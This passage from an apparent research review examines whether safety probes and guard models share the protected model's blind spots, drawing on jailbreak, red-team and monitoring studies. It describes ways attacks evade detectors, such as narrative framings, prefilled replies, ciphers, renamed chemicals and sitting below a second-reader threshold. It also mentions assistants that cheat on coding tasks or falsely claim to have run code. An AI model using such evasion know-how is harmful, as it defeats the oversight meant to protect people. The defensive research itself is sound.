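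The percentages from Kim and colleagues don't apply to guard models. When the only labels are safe and unsafe, two detectors that are both wrong about a prompt must have given the same answer, so the figure would always be 100%. The important figure for safeguards is how often both detectors are wrong, which is closer to what Goel and colleagues measured.

### Newer models and safety judgments

Newer studies have found shared errors in tasks somewhat closer to a guard model's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two replies. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60. The three models were right about 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

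On RewardBench, a broader collection, these three models were right 92% of the time, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56. Between frontier models and small open-weight models, the correlation was only 0.07. The small models made far more errors, which alone limits the correlation to roughly 0.4, but 0.07 is well below that. This is mildly encouraging for the usual arrangement, in which a small guard protects a large model, although a guard that errs independently because it is much weaker offers little protection.

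*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine together provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, compared with 71% in the jailbreak experiment. The two figures use different measures of difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the protected model's own failures, whereas Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators, which can be low even on a question that misleads every language model.

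Models' errors can be highly correlated without a shared blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

### A guard from the same family as the protected model

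Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families, a reasonable concern for an operator who protects a Llama model with Llama Guard. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models that shared neither already agreed about 40% of the time.

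*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels and found a clear family effect. Hossain and colleagues found such an effect in only one of three comparisons.

| Task | Judges | Error correlation within a family or developer, minus the correlation across |
|---|---|---|
| Checking product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 combinations of model and prompt | +0.19 |
| Choosing a reply, UltraFeedback (Hossain and colleagues) | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | +0.19 |
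| Choosing a reply, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | The same ten judges | −0.08 |
| Choosing a reply, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | Six frontier models | −0.02 |

In the second and third rows, each same-family pair is one model with two different prompts, so even identical weights didn't reliably produce more shared errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found shared blind spots between models with no common lineage, but didn't identify the cause. Choosing a guard from another family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

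Guard models can disagree a good deal. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited three guards on sentences from training data and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while Llama Guard scored 0.340 and 0.301 with them. These scores compare verdicts rather than errors, so they don't show which guard was right when two disagreed.

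Similarity may matter more when the guard judges replies. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong, and the judges were more lenient towards models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

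The attacks that Zhao and colleagues used provide weak evidence that Llama Guard 3 shares some of Llama's blind spots. The guard caught a smaller share of the persuasive rewrites and persona templates that had jailbroken Llama 3 8B than of those that had jailbroken Qwen2 7B. But different prompts had succeeded on each model, and if Llama 3 resists obvious attacks better, the ones that succeed on it will be subtler and harder for any guard to catch.

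The studies of question answering can't settle this. Getting a chemistry question wrong is a different error from misjudging a harmful request, and developers fine-tune guards for a task that ordinary chat models don't perform. The questions are also the same for every model, while an attacker keeps changing the prompt until something works. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the requests that got past the guard when the attack added framing sentences were mostly different from those that got past it when the attack rewrote the prompt, with a correlation of 0.066.

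These studies also compare whole models rather than probes. If the guard shares the protected model's misjudgment and the probe inherits it, all three make the same error. But a probe can avoid an error in the model it reads. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of safety classifiers to predict when the classifier was wrong. Depending on the classifier and the data, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier missed, compared with 7% to 56% for a detector that used only surface features of the text. A model's activations can therefore contain signs of its own mistakes, at least for a probe trained to detect them.

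### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested a probe, a guard model and the protected model on the same prompts, asked the protected model whether each request was harmful, and reported which prompts each of the three misjudged at equal false alarm rates.

Mishra and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Their study covers 15 protected models and Llama Guard 3, with detectors set to the same false alarm rate, but it compares the detectors with each model's refusals rather than its judgment of harm.

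Their averages still limit how often both guards could have missed the same prompt. Among harmful prompts that the models answered, Latent Guard caught about 18% when it read the end of the template, and Llama Guard caught about 19%. Together they caught at most 37%, so at least 63% got past both. If Llama Guard caught everything that Latent Guard did, 81% got past both. Independent errors would give 66%, and the averages fit any correlation between the two guards' errors from about −0.2 to almost 1. The joint miss rate is high in every case, though most of the answers that Mishra and colleagues audited gave no harmful help.

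Both detectors might miss these prompts without either inheriting the model's misjudgments. According to Mishra and colleagues, Karne (2026) found that guard models and monitors of a model's internals flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones, and attributes this to how explicit the requests are. If blunt wording both makes the model refuse and triggers the two detectors, softly worded requests will get past all three.

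Distinguishing that explanation from inherited error would take a fairly large experiment. A correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 with 100 prompts and about 0.06 with 1,000, provided that each detector both catches and misses a substantial share of the prompts.

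## Can better labels or reading the reply free a probe from the model's mistake?

Better labels or reading the reply can often free a probe from the model's mistake, at least on the attacks researchers have tried. On a large set of known jailbreaks, a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught at least 72% of the prompts that Gemini itself failed to flag when asked. The same probe did badly on harmful requests rewritten as stories, but Gemini correctly flagged at least half of the rewrites the probe missed. Reading the reply gives a probe more evidence, but the model must first write part of the answer.

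### What new labels could fix

New labels should help if a framing leaves readable signs of harm in the activations that the probe does not use, but not if it removes them all, because the probe then has nothing to learn from.

In the earlier example, the model judges harm by $a$ and ignores $c$, which records that the text describes a theft. A severe framing lowered $a$ to 0 and left $c$ at 5, and a probe trained on plain requests missed the attack. Suppose the builder adds similar framed attacks to the training data, labelled as harmful, until they make up half of the harmful examples. The harmful average of $(a, c)$ moves from (5, 5) to (2.5, 5), while the harmless average stays at (1, 1). The probe's direction changes from (4, 4) to (1.5, 4), which puts most of the weight on $c$. Ignoring scaling, the framed attack scores 20 and the average harmless request scores 5.5. The halfway threshold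 is about 14.6, so the probe catches the attack even though the model still misjudges it.

If the framing had also lowered $c$ to 1, the same training would give the framed attack a score of 2, below the average harmless request's 3.5, so the probe would still miss the attack.

If new labels help, the probe may still have inherited its old misses from the model, but the improvement shows that it didn't have to. The builder would also need harmless requests in the same framings.

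Schwarz and Luo et al. each got better results from new labels, but these gains don't show whether better labels can stop a probe from repeating the model's mistakes on framed attacks. Schwarz used no jailbreaks, and Luo et al.'s classifier may have learned to predict compliance.

### Expert labels on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 41 attacks spread over several messages, and 1,206 ordinary prompts. Cybersecurity experts had labelled the short attacks, so those labels didn't depend on Gemini's judgment. The set contained no jailbreaks or narrative rewrites, so the results show how well a probe trained on plain attacks works on prompts framed in those ways, but not how much training on framed attacks would help.

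The probe they used in most of their experiments scores each token with a small neural network, computes weighted averages of the scores over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. They also tried a version that keeps the highest-scoring single tokens, and probes designed by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results.

For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each prompt. Flash is also the protected model, so this amounts to asking it for its own judgment.

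| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Similar probe, highest tokens | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Early AlphaEvolve probe | 9.3% | 42.3% | 28.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

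These overall rates don't show which prompts each detector missed, but they limit how many errors the probe could have inherited. Of 17,108 known jailbreaks, Flash missed about 1,495 and the selected probe missed about 412. Even if Flash also missed all 412 of those, the probe caught at least about 1,083, or 72%, of the jailbreaks that Flash missed.

The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 prompts in the test set of narrative rewrites, and Flash missed 89. Flash therefore correctly flagged at least 94 of the probe's misses, so by this measure the probe can't have inherited those. Anywhere from none to all of the other 89 could be inherited.

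Asking Flash to classify a request may change its judgment, as any direct question might. Flash also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe did, so some of its advantage on stories may come from a lower threshold for flagging.

The stories did not remove all signs of harm from Gemini's activations, because some probes caught many stories that others missed, even though all of them read the same layer of the same model. The selected probe rarely missed known jailbreaks but missed many stories, while the early AlphaEvolve probe had almost the opposite weakness. Keeping the highest tokens instead of the highest window nearly halved the misses on stories, but it also raised more false alarms on security questions, and its results varied more between training runs.

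The errors on long documents came more clearly from the probe itself. The linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks placed inside long stretches of code, because averaging over so many tokens dilutes the signal. The selected probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0%, and Flash missed 6.1% when prompted. Training a simpler attention probe on long documents also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

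The selected probe still missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several messages, while Flash missed 13.5%. The training set had only 41 such attacks, so more labels might help. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Synthetic labels on Claude

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to training on disguised attacks with outside labels. They trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using synthetic conversations generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who found that training on more transformed versions of the examples generally made their text classifiers more robust.

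The labels weren't entirely independent of the protected model, because a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 scored each conversation and the probe learned to match those scores. If the classifier and Claude both missed the same kind of harm, the probe could have learned that mistake from the labels as well as from the activations. But the probe did about as well when the researchers used the yes/no labels from the synthetic data instead, so the source of the labels probably made little difference.

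The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get harmful answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

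This is hard to reconcile with the idea that probes usually inherit the errors that jailbreaks cause. People had designed these attacks to get answers out of a Claude model, yet the probe stopped nearly as many as a separate reader did. The evidence is indirect, though, because Cunningham and colleagues didn't report which requests Claude misjudged or how a probe trained without disguised attacks would have done. Their probe also read the reply, where harm may be easier to see.

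### Why the reply helps

A reply can spell out harm that the request only hints at. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that, on Llama, replies to PAIR attacks had strong harmfulness readings even though the prompts read as harmless.

Some attacks also become visible only when the model starts to answer. An attacker can split a harmful question into fragments, hide them in a page of code, and ask the model to put them back together. A detector that reads only the prompt has to reassemble the question itself, but one that reads the reply doesn't have to once the model has started writing out the question.

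The reply alone can also be misleading. Attackers have had models replace the names of chemicals with harmless words such as food flavourings, so that the answer looks like a recipe without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate text classifiers for the prompt and the reply with one that reads both together. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the drop to two could be chance.

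A probe on the protected model doesn't need to be given the prompt separately, because the activations at each token of the reply already depend on the prompt. But they also depend on the framing, so a story could still affect them.

Applying the probe to the reply is therefore a useful remedy, but it is a poor test of whether the probe inherited the model's mistake. Because the reply adds new text, a probe can catch it after missing the prompt for either of two reasons. The prompt's activations may have contained signs of harm that the probe failed to use, or they may have contained none.

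Training such a probe has a complication. The labels describe whole conversations, but the probe has to score unfinished ones, and a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in a training conversation the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's smoothed score at token $t$ and $\tau$ is 1. If two positions have scores of −3 and 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any position with a high score.

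### The cost of waiting

An alarm during the reply comes after the model has written part of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. Even an attack flagged in the last sentence counts as stopped, though a user who sees the text as it appears would already have most of the answer. An operator could hold back each passage until the probe has scored it, but users would wait longer.

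A probe that needed only the first few tokens of the reply would avoid most of this drawback. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, first published in June 2026, claimed that such a probe works against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. The paper reported that a linear probe on the first five generated tokens stopped all 40 attacks on each of seven models, while Llama Guard 3 detected none. It also reported signs that some of the probes recognised stock opening phrases and failed when the wording changed.

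None of these results can now be relied on. In November 2026, the author, Subhadip Mitra, added a note to report that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported, including the evidence about surface features and the comparison with Llama Guard. Mitra keeps only a theoretical argument, that a defence which intervenes only when activations look unlike harmless ones will miss any attack that makes them look harmless. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how often an attacker can make activations look harmless.

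### When experts set off the alarm

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes that score a reply as the model writes it often flag harmless discussions among biologists, because the discussions use the same technical terms as harmful requests. Better labels haven't fixed this common fault, which appeared even when the training data included many harmless examples from the field.

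They attribute the false alarms to how the probes combine token scores. In earlier designs, a few tokens with very high scores could determine the result. Their probe instead learns from the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one alarming word has less influence. In harmless training conversations, they also penalise the probe for uneven scores across the passages it scores highest.

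The new design raised the share of harmful conversations caught by 35.55% relative to a strong earlier probe, with false alarms fixed at 1%. It also raised AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.982, removing 31.2% of the remaining error. One test set compared attacks involving weapons with ordinary WildChat conversations, so a probe could do well on it partly by recognising the topic. Another contained both permitted and forbidden conversations about biology, which is a better test of whether the probe detects harm. The gains were much smaller on shorter conversations about other high-stakes subjects.

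Since the improvement came from a different way of combining scores, the earlier probes must have left useful information in the activations unused. But the main problem here was false alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about misses caused by a framing.

Smoothing the scores also delays the alarm slightly. When the probe runs, it keeps a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.1. If the score suddenly rose from −4 to 4, the average would cross a threshold of 0 after seven tokens, which is only a few words. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the harmful content to appear.

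### A confident miss never reaches the second reader

Another possible remedy is to pair a probe with a language model that checks the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues' system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and lets a language model decide the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

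The weakness is at the lower threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks. The probe blocks 50 of them outright, gives 30 a doubtful score, and scores 20 as clearly harmless because of their misleading framing. The second reader blocks 80% of the attacks it receives.

| Arrangement | Blocked by probe | Sent to reader | Blocked by reader | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow doubtful range | 50 | 30 | 24 | 26 |
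| Narrow range, perfect reader | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Wider doubtful range | 50 | 45 | 36 | 14 |
| Reader checks everything | – | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Even a perfect reader can't stop the 20 attacks that it never receives. Lowering the threshold so that 15 of them count as doubtful helps more, and the pair then misses fewer attacks than the reader would alone. But if the lower threshold raises the share of harmless requests in the doubtful range from 5% to 20%, the reader has to check 1,980 harmless requests instead of 495.

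The more the framing misleads the probe, the lower the threshold for a second reading must be. The doubtful range would have had to extend at least 5.3 points below the blocking threshold for a second reader to receive any of Alotaibi and Ahmed's framed attacks on Vicuna.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe in Anthropic's system sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, while the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore checked about 110 conversations for each one the system would have refused.

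The probe also affects the decision at the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. If the probe gives a conversation −3, the classifier must give it about 3.7 to bring the total to zero. An inherited error could therefore lower the final score even when the conversation reaches the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This may explain why combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The lower correlation is also evidence against a large shared error, although shared errors on a small group of attacks could still go unnoticed.

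People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the assembled system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. An earlier version, which used a text classifier as its first stage, had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 in the new test, so replacing the first text classifier with a probe did not visibly reduce robustness. If framings often made the probe confidently miss harm, these attackers would probably have found more such misses. However, they also had to get past Claude's own refusals, and all the target questions were about weapons that can cause mass casualties.

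In the Gemini system, the second check may not be independent of the probe. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checks prompts that a probe on its own activations scores as uncertain, both judgments depend on the same model. A framing that leads Flash to call a harmful prompt safe when asked could also get that prompt past the probe.

### When sharing the model's internals is an advantage

A probe can also benefit from the protected model's abilities, because it reads that model's activations. He, Sel and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers, and probes trained on the original models still detected harmful intent, with an AUROC of up to about 0.989. The model has to decode a cipher to answer, so its activations can contain the meaning of a request whose text looks like nonsense. A guard model that can't decode the cipher has much less information for judging the request.

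*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) argues more broadly for shared internals. The researchers trained Qwen3.6 27B to play a second role, an observer that answers questions about what the assistant has done or would do. The observer shares the assistant's weights and has access to the same computation. In training, the researchers checked its answers against the assistant's actual behaviour, so the labels didn't depend on what the assistant said about itself.

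The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on tests left out of training. Two larger models trained on the same data, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this as evidence that access to the model's internals helps.

The gap probably overstates the observer's advantage. An outside model with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained outside models may have been poor choices, or the training may have made them worse at the task. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer only roughly matched an outside model, GLM-5.3.

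The questions also favoured the observer. They included whether the assistant had changed its ethical judgment to please a user, falsely claimed to have run some code, or cheated on a programming task. The assistant's own computation may contain evidence about its behaviour that never appears in the text. But whether a request about a tiger enclosure is harmful depends on the request, and if the framing has misled the assistant, an observer that shares its computation could make the same mistake.

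One of the tests does involve harm. It pairs an innocent biology or chemistry question with a dangerous context, and the task is to tell whether the assistant changed its answer because of that context. The observer did slightly worse on this test than the best alternative.

An observer might be more useful against jailbreaks if asked about the assistant's behaviour instead of the request. The observer is partly trained to predict how edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. An operator could ask whether the assistant would still answer if the user removed the heist novel and asked the question directly. If the answer is no, the framing has probably changed the assistant's behaviour, and the operator can send the request to another reader. The observer wouldn't have to recognise the harm, but none of the paper's evaluations tests this on jailbreaks.
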